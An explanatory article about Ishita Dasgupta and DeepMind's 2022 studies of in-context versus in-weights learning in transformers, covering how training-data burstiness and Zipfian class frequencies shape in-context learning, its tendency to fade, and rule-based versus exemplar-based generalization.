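# Ishita Dasgupta and DeepMind's research on in-context learning in transformers

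## Learning from a prompt, and Dasgupta's part in the research

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It draws on both its training and the prompt, the text a user supplies. Training makes lasting changes to the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, but the prompt affects the output only while the model is processing it. Ishita Dasgupta, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, studies how models learn from these two sources, often using methods that psychologists first developed to study people.

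A made-up word shows the difference between the two. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just built, a prompt defining a "Gigamuru" as a type of Japanese musical instrument. GPT-3 then had to use the word in a sentence. It produced "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift", followed by a sentence about playing it at home. The word does not exist, so its meaning could only have come from the prompt. GPT-3 used other invented words about as well, though it wrote the past tense of "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, as "screeghed". The demonstration covered five words and gives no success rate.

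If someone asks the model for the capital of Peru and the prompt does not contain the answer, the model can give it only if training stored that fact in the weights. Brown and colleagues measured this kind of recall with TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and gave GPT-3 no documents to consult. It answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2% when the prompt also included solved questions. The solved questions presumably helped by showing what an answer should look like, since they did not contain the answers to the new ones. Even a trivia quiz can therefore draw on both the weights and the prompt, and separating their effects requires an experiment designed to do so.

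### Two ways for a transformer to learn

GPT-3 is a transformer, a neural network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 and that current language models still use. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates the numbers at each position with a weighted mixture of the numbers at earlier positions. The network calculates the proportions of the mixture anew for each text. When GPT-3 writes a sentence about a Gigamuru, attention lets it use the phrase "Japanese musical instrument" from a few lines above.

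All of this happens without changing the model's weights, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. The weights change during training, when the model predicts the next token in a passage and an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each adjustment is called a "gradient update", and storing information this way is called in-weights learning. It is slow and needs many examples, but the information stays in the weights for every later user.

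In-context learning means using examples or information in the prompt to handle something new, without changing the model's weights. A single definition can be enough, but the learning doesn't carry over to a new conversation, where "Gigamuru" is a meaningless string again unless the prompt defines it. In-context learning also uses far less data than fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset and is therefore a form of in-weights learning. Brown and colleagues typically put 10 to 100 examples in a prompt, while fine-tuning at the time typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands.

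Researchers define in-context learning differently. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, use a fairly narrow definition, in which a model generalizes rapidly from a few examples of a concept it was not trained on. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses the term for any adaptation to a given context, by any kind of model, and criticizes later work for narrowing a broad idea to transformers that predict the next token. The DeepMind experiments test transformers, mostly on labelling things from examples, so the narrow definition is the relevant one here.

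Chan, Santoro and colleagues compare this pairing of a slow store with a fast one to the theory of complementary learning systems, which holds that the neocortex learns gradually from a great deal of experience while the hippocampus holds recent associations. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose. Neuroscientists think that the hippocampus keeps recent events in the strengths of its connections, whereas a transformer keeps recent text in its temporary activations.

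Examples almost never determine the answer for every new case. Suppose a prompt shows three whatpus, all of them brown ("whatpu" is another made-up word from Brown and colleagues' prompt, for a small furry animal). These examples don't determine whether a small, furry, grey animal is a whatpu, because they fit both "small and furry" and "small, furry and brown". More generally, let *f* and *g* be two ways of labelling things that agree on every example so far and disagree on a new item *x*. The examples don't favour *f*(*x*) over *g*(*x*), so a learner that reliably answers *f*(*x*) must have a preference of its own, called its inductive bias. To find it, an experimenter has to test the learner on held-back items for which the candidate answers differ. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) did this for both kinds of learning in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in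 context vs weights*.

### Why GPT-3's ability was a puzzle

By 2016, several groups had already built networks that learn from examples in their input, using training designed for that purpose, called meta-training. This usually involves shuffling the labels between training sequences. A handwritten character might be labeled 0 in one sequence and 1 in the next, so memorizing its label doesn't help, and the network can only reduce its error by using the labels in the current sequence.

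OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the web. Words in such text mostly keep their meanings from one page to the next, so memorizing those meanings helps with prediction. Chan, Santoro and colleagues point out that neither the transformer design nor the training objective was explicitly aimed at in-context learning. Yet GPT-3 could pick up a task from a handful of examples, and on TriviaQA it outscored the best fine-tuned models that also answered without consulting documents.

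OpenAI had already seen a weak form of the ability in GPT-2, which scored 4% on one set of questions, and Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to test whether a much larger model would do better. They suspected that the ability came from passages of text that repeat the same small task several times, as a page of worked sums does, because a model has to pick up the pattern as it goes to predict such passages well. But they did not test which features of the text mattered, or whether the ability came from the text at all rather than from the transformer.

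They also could not tell how much a model was learning from its prompt. A model that translates after being given three translated sentences may have recognized a task it already knew from training. Brown and colleagues thought tasks fell along a spectrum from recognition to learning, with translation near the recognition end and tasks involving invented words among the most likely to be learned from the prompt. By 2022 several papers were arguing that language models mostly draw on their training. Chan, Santoro and colleagues disagreed because their small transformers could label characters that had never appeared in training.

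*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of progress and open problems in that field, lists in-context learning as surprising, partly because the weights stay fixed and smaller models did not seem to have the ability. Size clearly helps in language models, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The standard model in the experiments of Chan, Santoro and colleagues learned from context when the training data were right, although it had only 12 layers and represented each token with 64 numbers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses 12,288 numbers per token.

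### From physics to language models

Dasgupta studied engineering physics at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and received a PhD in physics from Harvard in 2020. Her doctoral research, in the laboratory of computational neuroscientist Sam Gershman, examined how people learn and make decisions when the brain can do only so much computation. She tested her models with online experiments on human participants. She then joined Tom Griffiths's computational cognitive science laboratory at Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher before moving to DeepMind.

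Two projects from Dasgupta's graduate years resemble the later work. In both, she studied what a network does beyond the cases its training covered, and how far the training accounts for it. In 2017, while visiting Noah Goodman's group at Stanford, she examined networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. She wrote in an old résumé that these networks relied on local shortcuts and failed to build the meaning of a sentence from its parts, and that adding suitable training data raised their performance on new cases from 50% to 85%. During a 2018 internship at DeepMind under Matt Botvinick, she helped to show that a network could learn to reason about cause and effect through trial-and-error training that did not teach causal reasoning directly.

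Dasgupta says on her website that she uses machine learning to model human reasoning. She also applies the approaches of cognitive science to "black-box" AI systems, whose behaviour anyone can observe but whose inner workings are hard to understand. Her longer-term aim is to combine the two to build better, more human-like AI.

The second half of that programme has a practical argument behind it. Psychologists have long had to study minds they cannot take apart, and they have become good at designing stimuli for which rival explanations predict different responses. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, an essay that uses in-context learning as one of its examples, argues that this skill in making sense of complicated behaviour is often worth more to AI research than any particular finding about natural intelligence. A test designed for people can be informative about a network even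 if the network responds quite differently, so the argument does not require language models to think as people do.

Her undated website lists her as a research scientist at DeepMind in New York. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists her as a co-author at Google DeepMind, the company's present name. That study is a fair example of her approach. It borrows four categories from research on human intuition. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable. Lepori and colleagues found directions in the internal activity of language models that separate these categories, usually more reliably than the probability the model assigns to the sentence, and used the same directions to predict how human participants sort such sentences.

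### The two papers of 2022

Chan, a DeepMind researcher, is first author of both 2022 papers introduced above. Each is usually cited as "Chan et al., 2022", as is a third paper, on reinforcement learning. The citation omits Dasgupta's name, which appears near the front of the author list on only one of the two papers introduced above, and makes it easy to credit her with the wrong results.

The data paper is about which training data lead a transformer to learn from context. Stephanie Chan wrote it with seven co-authors: Felix Hill, Andrew Lampinen, James McClelland, Pierre Richemond, Adam Santoro, Aaditya Singh and Jane Wang. Chan lists it in *Selected research* as an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main conferences in machine learning. Dasgupta is not an author, so the findings on burstiness (items that recur close together) and on rare classes are not hers. Chan and the other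 authors thank her and 14 other colleagues in the acknowledgements for feedback and discussion.

Chan and Dasgupta share first authorship of the context-versus-weights paper, with a note that they contributed equally. Their co-authors are Junkyung Kim, Dharshan Kumaran, Lampinen and Hill. They presented it at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop called Memory in Artificial and Real Intelligence, or MemARI. Vo (2022), writing for Intel shortly before the event, gives the date as 2 December and reports 34 accepted papers. The workshop covered how machines and living things store information and use it over time (MemARI, 2022), which suits a comparison of two places where a transformer can keep what it has learned. Workshop papers tend to be short reports of early results, and this one is short. Its central test comes from earlier work by Dasgupta, Erin Grant and Griffiths.

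Not all lists of Dasgupta's publications are reliable, because other researchers share her name. Adobe Research's *Ishita Dasgupta* describes a different person, who has a doctorate on live video streaming from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The dblp bibliography *Ishita Dasgupta 0001* separates the two, and it correctly includes the context-versus-weights paper and omits the data paper. ML Anthology's *Dasgupta, Ishita* mixes work by people with the same name, listing a paper on generating realistic images of hands among her studies of reasoning.

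### How the two questions fit together

The data paper is about when a transformer learns from its context, and the second paper is about how a transformer that does so generalizes. The standard test of learning from context doesn't settle the second question. The experimenter shows the model a few labeled examples of each of two unfamiliar characters, then asks for the label of another drawing of one of them. A model could pass by finding a simple rule that separates the two characters, or by comparing the new drawing with each example and using the label of the closest. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues could therefore train a transformer on tasks of this kind until it learned from context, without pushing it toward either strategy, and then test it on a case where the two strategies give different answers.

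Anyone who uses a language model faces a version of the second question. A company that wants a model to apply its refund policy can fine-tune it on past decisions, which stores the information in the weights, or paste the same decisions into the prompt. Both methods may work equally well on routine claims. Any difference would show up on a claim that resembles one past case in some respects and another in others. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues found such a difference in their small transformers, which mostly applied rules when the information was in the weights and relied on similarity to examples when it was in the context. Results from large language models complicated this finding. The question also arises only if a model can learn from its context at all, which depends heavily on its training data.

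## How training data make a transformer learn from context

Text differs from standard image-classification datasets. A word like "hippocampus" is rare overall, but a page that contains it once often contains it several times, a pattern called burstiness. A few words are very common and most are rare, and many words change meaning with context. In the image datasets, the classes are about equally common, appear at random and keep one label each. Chan, Santoro and colleagues suspected that these features of text produce in-context learning. In the data paper, they tested this on small artificial datasets in which they could change one feature at a time.

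### The training sequences and the two tests

The researchers used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character is a class with a number as its label. A training sequence contains eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query. The transformer has to predict the query's label, and training adjusts its weights based only on its error on that label. Unlike in meta-training, each character keeps the same label throughout training.

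In a bursty sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight context images. A second character also appears three times, so the model can't succeed by repeating the most common label. The model can match the query to images in the context and copy their label, or use the label it learned from earlier sequences. In a non-bursty sequence, the images are drawn at random, so the context rarely helps and the model must rely on what it learned earlier.

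Both methods give the right answer on bursty sequences, so accuracy there can't show which one a model uses. Chan, Santoro and colleagues therefore added two tests. To test in-context learning, they showed the model four drawings each of two characters absent from training, with one character randomly labeled 0 and the other 1, and had it label another drawing of one of them. They compared only the model's outputs for 0 and 1, so guessing gives an accuracy of 1/2. To test in-weights learning, they had the model label a character from training that appeared nowhere in the context, so the answer could only come from the weights. Guessing on this test usually gives 1/1600.

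### Four changes to the data

The first change was to the share of bursty sequences. More of them meant more in-context learning and less in-weights learning.

The researchers then fixed that share at 90% and varied the number of characters. Going from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. Each character appears less often when there are more of them, but this explains only part of the weaker memory, because the model with 1,600 characters memorized them much more slowly even when the number of exposures to each was the same. Rotating and mirroring the images gave 12,800 classes, and in-context learning improved again. This result is harder to interpret because some characters look the same when rotated or mirrored, so one image could have several labels.

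In the third experiment, each character had a set of possible labels, and each sequence used one of them consistently, much as "bank" usually keeps one meaning through a passage. Increasing the number of labels per character was enough by itself to make the model learn more from context. With several labels, the model can use memory to narrow the answer to a few candidates, but it needs the context to choose between them.

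The fourth change was to how much the images within a class varied. In the easiest condition, a character always appeared as the same image. Other conditions added random noise to the pixels, and the hardest used all 20 people's drawings. Chan, Santoro and colleagues were surprised that more variation tended to increase in-context learning. Variation made the task harder in general, but it hindered memorization more than it hindered matching.

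### Why rare but bursty classes favour the context

Suppose a model trains on 12,800 equally common characters. Each one is the query in about one of every 12,800 sequences, so the updates that would store its label are far apart. Copying the label of a matching image in the context works the same way for every character, so every bursty sequence trains the model to do it. In these experiments, in-context learning needed both rare characters and bursty sequences.

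Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, turned a version of this intuition into a theory. (The first author is Bryan Chan, a different researcher from Stephanie Chan.) Their simplified model has a memory predictor *g*, which stores a separate answer for each input *x*, and a context predictor *h*, which averages the labels in the context and gives more weight to inputs that resemble *x*. The output is a mixture:

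*f* = *w* · *g*(*x*) + (1 − *w*) · *h*(context, *x*)

The weight *w* can differ from case to case, and training moves it toward whichever predictor has had the smaller error on that case. For a well-chosen *g*, with *C* possible labels and *N* earlier examples of *x*, the avoidable part of the error is roughly

((*C* − 1)/2) · (ln *N*)/*N*

With ten labels this is about 1.04 after 10 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The error of *h*, by contrast, has a floor that depends on how many labels in the context are irrelevant. In the setting the paper plots, where four of the eight labels are irrelevant, the floor is about 0.13. The model should therefore use the context for a class it has rarely seen and switch to memory once it has seen enough examples.

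Small transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. They stopped using the context sooner for common classes than for rare ones, so for a while the same network relied on its weights for common classes and on the context for rare ones. Adding enough noise to the inputs made in-context learning last throughout training, even with the same class frequencies. Chan, Chen and colleagues conclude that the data distribution matters because it affects how easily a model can learn the answers in its weights. This seems a better general explanation than a list of helpful data features, and it accounts for the surprising effect of variation within a class.

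### A mixture of common and rare classes

Large language models can both recall facts and learn from a prompt, but none of the models described so far in the data paper kept both abilities. In those experiments every class was equally common. Chan, Santoro and colleagues next tried a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of a class depends on its rank *x* in order of frequency:

*p*(*x*) ∝ 1/*x*^α

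When α is 0, all classes are equally common. When α is 1, the second most common class appears half as often as the first, and the third appears one-third as often as the first. With 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up about 29% of the data when α is 1, compared with 0.08% when α is 0. When α is 3, the three most common make up 97%.

With α at 0, the models learned from context and memorized nothing. As α increased, in-context learning weakened and memory for the ten most common classes improved. Near α = 1 the models did well at both in-context learning and memorization, apparently because the common classes were frequent enough to memorize while the many rare ones kept the context useful. The models did not memorize the rare classes at any value of α. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but the authors call this a coincidence and note that the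 best value may differ under other training conditions.

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) ran a similar comparison on small transformers and on 530 people across several experiments. Participants saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers, and had to choose a number from 0 to 9. The right answer was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Nobody told them this rule, so they could either discover it or memorize the number for each picture.

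As α rose, people and transformers switched from using the rule to relying on memory at about the same point, near α = 1. People who trained with α at 0 scored 85.7% on new pictures, which require the rule, and 7.3% on old pictures with no match in the ring, which require memory. With α at 4, the scores were 17.0% and 97.4%. To score 97.4%, participants mostly had to remember a single number, because one picture was the query in 139 of the 150 training trials and the memory test drew its pictures from the same skewed distribution.

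This study also casts doubt on the good balance at α = 1. The balance appeared only in the average across its transformers, as some learned the rule and others memorized. About 7% scored above chance on both tests, but they did so partly by picking a random label from the context. Only 5 of 127 people did well on both. Results were better when half of the queries were drawn evenly from all pictures and half from a skewed distribution with α = 2. Under this mixture, 62% of the transformers and 34% of the people learned both methods.

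This doesn't overturn the 2022 result, because the tasks differ too much. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield used ten labels and a rule about position, and their standard network had only two attention layers, although networks of up to ten layers showed the same split. Their findings do suggest that a Zipfian distribution doesn't reliably produce both abilities, and that getting both depends on enough repetition and enough variety in the same data.

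Training order affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied pictures first and repeated ones later did better on the rule than those who saw them in the reverse order, and they remembered the repeated pictures just as well. Transformers trained in two such phases lost the method they had learned in the first phase while learning the method for the second.

### Whether the network has to be a transformer

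GPT-3's ability to learn from context might have come from its design as well as its data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues repeated their training with two kinds of recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. They matched these networks to the transformer in depth, layer size and number of weights, and searched widely for good training settings. No recurrent network scored above chance on in-context learning. The transformers were also slightly better at in-weights learning, so the recurrent networks had not simply learned to memorize instead.

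Later work has weakened this finding. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, tried 13 designs on several tasks, including the Omniglot one, which took 1,512 training runs. When at least 90% of the sequences were bursty, the best runs of all three recurrent designs learned from context. The average run still failed, and Lee and colleagues attributed the successes to luck with the settings. On simpler tasks where memorizing did not help, all 13 designs learned from context. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, obtained similar results with multi-layer perceptrons, plain networks without attention, which matched transformers on artificial tasks for the same amount of computation.

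The claim that recurrent networks can't learn from context under these conditions is therefore wrong, but transformers still have a practical advantage. In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's ring task, transformers readily learned from context, while recurrent and plain networks learned nothing from it. Attention seems to make in-context learning much easier without being strictly necessary. The design of the transformer matters too. When half of the sequences were bursty, Lee and colleagues found a strong preference for the context in a network built like Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, but not in one built like GPT-2. They suspect that the difference comes from how the two designs encode position.

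### In-context learning can fade

In the 2022 experiments, some models shifted from using context to relying on memory as training went on. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that this shift was much more general. They used a setting that had strongly favoured learning from context, with 1,600 characters and only bursty sequences, and trained for up to 50 million steps, whereas the 2022 runs had stopped at 500,000. In-context learning rose to a peak and then declined while the training error kept falling, so a developer who watched only that error would have missed the decline.

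Adding layers did not prevent the decline in in-context learning. Training on more classes slowed it, and a Zipfian distribution with α = 1 delayed the peak. Stopping training early at α = 1 gave a network with some in-context and some in-weights learning, in line with the 2022 result. At α = 2, in-context learning never appeared. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, was the most effective remedy. It seemed to stop the decline over the periods tested but left the models with little or no in-weights learning.

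The theory of Chan, Chen and colleagues explains fading when memory ends up more accurate than the context. It leaves open the case that Singh, Chan and colleagues studied, where either method can solve the training task completely. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) investigated that case in a two-layer transformer in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They found that the model came to use its weights to choose among the labels in the context, rather than relying on ordinary memorization. For example, the training data may give character X label 24 and character Y label 25, while a test sequence swaps the two labels. Early in training, the model copies the label from the context and answers 25 for X. Later it answers 24, but if 24 is missing from the context, it does barely better than chance.

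Both strategies depend on the same second layer, which finds a label in the context and copies it to the output. They differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows it, so that the second layer can find the label whose image matches the query. As training continues, the first layer stops doing this, while the second hardly changes. The researchers call the relationship "coopetition" because the two strategies share the second layer but compete for the first.

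Sharing a second layer with the slower, later strategy helps to explain why in-context learning appears at all if it doesn't last. The network seems to reach in-context learning quickly on the way to the later strategy. When Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a new network on data that required in-context learning, it learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it a finished second layer from a network that had already switched to the later strategy.

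This account also led to a way to keep in-context learning from fading. If the context contains the same drawing as the query, instead of another person's drawing of the same character, matching becomes as accurate as the rival strategy. With this change, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. The 2022 advice to use varied drawings still applies across the dataset, but exact repetition within a sequence helps in-context learning last.

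### From labelled images to language

The image experiments show that suitable data can produce in-context learning in a transformer without meta-training, and they let researchers change the data in ways that would be hard with a web-sized collection of text. They can't be used to estimate how much burstiness or rare words contributed to GPT-3's ability. A language model predicts every token instead of one label at the end, and its text has no fixed division into items and labels. The test of in-context learning is also narrow, since the characters are new but the labels 0 and 1 are familiar from training. Whether in-context learning fades at larger scale is especially uncertain. In 2023 Singh, Chan and colleagues knew of no documented case in a large language model, and suggested that the many rare words in text might be delaying it.

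Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models to predict text, which is closer to the real case. They looked for induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that continue a repeated pattern. If "Gigamuru music" has occurred earlier and "Gigamuru" comes up again, an induction head attends to "music" and makes it a more likely prediction. Many researchers think that these heads underlie in-context learning, though others have found that a different set of heads is mostly responsible for it when a prompt gives worked examples.

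Burstiness combines two things that Aoyama and colleagues measured separately. Frequency is how often a token recurs within a passage, and reliability is how often the same token follows it the second time. They trained 60 small models on artificial text that imitated the word pairs of real text, with a different combination of the two in each case. Induction heads formed roughly when

reliability > 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

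For induction heads to form when 10% of tokens repeat earlier ones, the repeated tokens have to be followed by the same token as before about 37% of the time. If only 1% of tokens are repeats, this has to happen about 89% of the time. This reliability mattered more than twice as much as the frequency of repeats. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not with the reverse, although both give the same number of repeated pairs.

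This supports the importance of burstiness and makes the idea more precise, since repetition is of little use to a model unless it helps predict what comes next. The Zipfian distribution matters less by this account. Aoyama and colleagues also compared Zipfian, uniform and bell-shaped distributions, and found that the shape mattered only when frequency and reliability were close to the boundary. Their models had at most 350 million weights, far fewer than GPT-3, so the exact boundary may not hold for larger models.

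Chan, Chen and colleagues also found a small piece of evidence for the tradeoff in a commercial language model. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions and answers about where people live, including that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then wrote prompts stating that Kaitlyn lived in an invented city, Kjheergg, and asked where she lived. The original model always followed the prompt. The fine-tuned model sometimes answered with the memorized city, and even when it didn't, the memorized answer had become more probable. Fine-tuning on eight facts therefore made the model less responsive to its prompt, but the experiment is too small to show how often this happens in ordinary use.

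## Rules or similar examples: generalizing from context and from weights

Suppose a red triangle and a red square are both called "hib", and a blue square is called "fep". People typically call a blue triangle "fep", because colour alone explains all three examples and shape doesn't. Overall similarity favours neither label, because the blue triangle shares its colour with the blue square, a "fep", its shape with the red triangle, a "hib", and nothing with the red square.

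These words come from the context-versus-weights paper, but Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) had already introduced the test as the "partial exposure" condition in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML. Someone who answers "fep" is using rule-based generalization, which classifies a new item by the fewest features that explain the examples. Exemplar-based generalization uses all the features and classifies the item by its overall similarity to the examples. Psychologists have found evidence of both in people. Rules work well when familiar features appear in new combinations, while comparison with similar cases is safer when a subject has many rare exceptions.

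### Separating a preference for colour from a preference for rules

A learner could also answer "fep" just because it learns colours more easily than shapes. Dasgupta and colleagues call this kind of preference feature-level bias. To separate it from a preference for rules, they train a model from scratch on each of three sets of examples, then ask the same question. With the coloured shapes, they always ask about a blue triangle, and the right answer is "fep".

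| Condition | Training examples | Colour rule | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | red triangle "hib", blue square "fep" | "fep", but a shape rule fits equally well | tie |
| Zero shot | red square "hib", blue square "fep" | "fep" | "fep" |
| Partial exposure | red square "hib", blue square "fep", red triangle "hib" | "fep" | tie |

Under cue conflict, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer only reveals which feature the model prefers. Feature-level bias (FLB) is therefore

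FLB = cue-conflict accuracy − 0.5

A score of 0 means no preference. In this example, a positive score means a preference for colour and a negative score means a preference for shape.

The measure of the tendency toward exemplars or rules (EvR) is

EvR = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

The zero-shot examples include no triangles, so only the blue square resembles the blue triangle, and both kinds of learner answer "fep". The added red triangle is correctly labelled and fits the colour rule, so a rule-based learner's accuracy doesn't change and it scores 0. For an exemplar-based learner, the blue triangle now matches the blue square in colour and the red triangle in shape. If the learner weights the two features equally, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, for a score of 0.5.

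Dasgupta and colleagues checked EvR on models whose behaviour they already understood. The data were points on a plane, with the two coordinates as features. A linear classifier, which can only weigh each coordinate separately, scored 0. A Gaussian process, which predicts from nearby training points, scored high. Small neural networks scored in between, and wider ones scored higher.

The extra example also creates a misleading correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label (0.58 in their data), so EvR might only measure how strongly a model relies on such correlations. To test this, the researchers trained on other mixtures with the same correlation, and accuracy stayed much closer to the zero-shot level. They conclude that EvR measures something other than reliance on correlations. The comparison is imperfect, because those mixtures included some examples of the held-out combination,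 which would help any learner.

### Film reviews and faces

The same design works on ordinary data. In one experiment, a small recurrent network learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film", which occurs in about half of reviews and is no more common in positive ones than in negative ones. After training on reviews without the word, the network correctly classified 84% of the test reviews that contained it. The researchers then added training reviews that contained "film" but all had the opposite sentiment to the test reviews. Accuracy fell to 30.1%, giving an EvR of 0.54.

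An accuracy of 30.1% is lower than a tie would produce, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. The word "film" was also much easier for the network to learn than sentiment. When the two cues conflicted, its accuracy was only 19.7%, which means it usually classified by the word rather than by sentiment.

Photographs of celebrities gave better evidence of an exemplar tendency separate from feature-level bias. Dasgupta and colleagues trained image networks on six pairs of attributes, such as "male" and "blond hair", and compared EvR with feature-level bias across the pairs. The trend implied a positive EvR even for a pair in which neither attribute was easier to learn. This tendency made networks worse at recognizing blond men, who are rare in the collection. A network trained to recognize men without seeing any blond men classified 60% of blond men correctly when its training data included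 blond women. Removing all the blond women raised this to 75%.

The researchers concluded that standard neural networks are exemplar-based. None of these networks was a transformer, and all of them had learned through their weights rather than from a prompt.

### The same test from two sources

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues ran the partial exposure test on small transformers, once with the information in the weights and once with it in the context. They replaced the coloured shapes with lists of 64 numbers. The first 32 numbers formed one feature and the last 32 the other. Each feature had ten classes. Each class had a typical pattern, and the numbers in each stimulus varied randomly around it. They designed the two features to be equally easy, which removed the problem that "film" had caused.

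A, B and C stand for three of the first-half classes, and W, X, Y and Z for four of the second-half classes. The stimuli AW and AX have label 0 and BW has label 1, so the first half alone predicts the label. The test stimulus is BX. A rule based on the first half gives BX label 1, while similarity gives a tie because BX shares one half with BW and the other with AX.

As in the data paper, each training sequence consisted of labeled stimuli, here 12, followed by a query. In the weights condition, the queries were AW, AX and BW, and their labels stayed the same throughout training. The 12 stimuli before the query were random and didn't help predict its label, so the transformer had to store the labels in its weights. The researchers then tested the transformer on BX.

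The context condition needed a transformer that already learned from its context, so Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues first trained one on sequences that showed three classes four times each and ended with a query from one of the three. They chose the classes and labels separately for each sequence, as in meta-training. They then gave the trained model AW, AX and BW with their labels in the context, and BX as the query.

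They showed BW twice as often as either AW or AX, so that labels 0 and 1 were equally common. To detect guessing, they also included CY and CZ with label 2 in the context. A model that guessed would choose 2 about a third of the time, while one that compared BX with the examples would avoid it, because CY and CZ share nothing with BX.

This preliminary training rewarded both strategies equally. If a sequence labels GH as 0, SQ as 1 and RD as 2, and the query is another SQ, the rule "S means 1" works as well as finding the most similar examples. Equal reward doesn't prove that both are equally easy to learn. The context always included four examples of the query's own class, so matching on every feature always worked, and the transformer never had to handle a new combination of features before the test.

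When generalizing from weights, the transformers gave BX the label of BW every time in all ten training runs, which is wholly rule-based behavior. When generalizing from context, they chose the labels of AX and BW about equally often, as exemplar-based generalization predicts.

Attention offers a possible reason for the second result. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, analysed a simplified transformer with a single attention layer. Its prediction is a weighted average of the labels in the context:

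prediction = Σ *yⱼ* · exp(*sⱼ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*)

Here *yⱼ* is the label of example *j*, and *sⱼ* is a score for how well that example matches the query. Li and colleagues proved that training on a nearest-neighbour task can make the closest example dominate this average. In a transformer that works this way, AX and BW would match the query BX equally well. Applying this result to the DeepMind experiment is an inference, and the fit is imperfect. BW appeared twice as often as AX, so a simple average over examples should have leaned toward BW's label instead of splitting evenly.

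Training could change the exemplar tendency. In a further experiment, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues trained transformers on partial exposure sequences in which the right answer for the held-out combination always followed the rule. The stimuli and labels again changed from one sequence to the next. After this training, the transformers followed the rule on new sequences in all ten runs.

### Colours and shapes in a language model

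The researchers next gave the test to pretrained language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. The prompts used the coloured shapes and made-up words, repeated each example six times in shuffled order, and ended with a question about the blue triangle. In half of the test, colour predicted the label, as in the opening example. In the other half, shape predicted it. The red square was relabelled "fep", so the rule gave "hib" for the blue triangle. Each prompt was written in four phrasings, such as "red circle" and "a circle that is red", but the phrasing made no important difference.

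Words for colours and shapes are familiar to a language model, so the researchers could no longer assume that it had no preference between them. If a model answers "fep" 65% of the time when colour predicts the label, it may be using a colour rule, or it may simply favour colour. The control condition tells these apart by leaving out the red square, as in cue conflict. If the model still answers "fep" 65% of the time, the extra example made no difference and there is no evidence of a rule. The researchers defined "rule-ness" as the increase over the control:

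rule-ness = P(answer follows the predictive feature) − P(answer follows that feature in the control)

The control was necessary because the largest model preferred colour. People, by contrast, tend to extend a new word to things of the same shape. The researchers left the cause of the model's preference open. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that GPT-3 models also had strong preferences, favouring sentiment over superficial features such as punctuation when both fitted the examples in a prompt. Instructions and other interventions could often change which feature a model used, but strong preferences were hard to overcome.

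Rule-ness was positive for both colour and shape in the model with 70 billion weights, lower at 7 billion, and close to zero at 1 billion, where the model behaved almost exactly as pure exemplar-based generalization predicts. A bias toward the more common label can't explain the increase in the largest model, because the label the rule called for appeared only half as often as the other.

"Partly rule-based" is still a modest finding. The paper plots rule-ness on a scale that ends at 0.3, and a positive score doesn't mean that rules dominate. The film-review network would score about 0.10 by the same calculation (30.1% minus 19.7%), although it was strongly exemplar-based as measured by EvR. The two papers' scores therefore can't be compared directly.

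### Whether language teaches a model to use rules

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the large model learned to use rules from language. Much of language combines familiar parts in regular ways, and each regularity depends on only a few features. For example, English forms most plurals by adding "-s", whatever the noun refers to. Applying such regularities to new words in its context would help a model predict text, and enough practice might overcome a tendency to rely on similar examples. On this hypothesis, only larger models learn the pattern well enough to use it.

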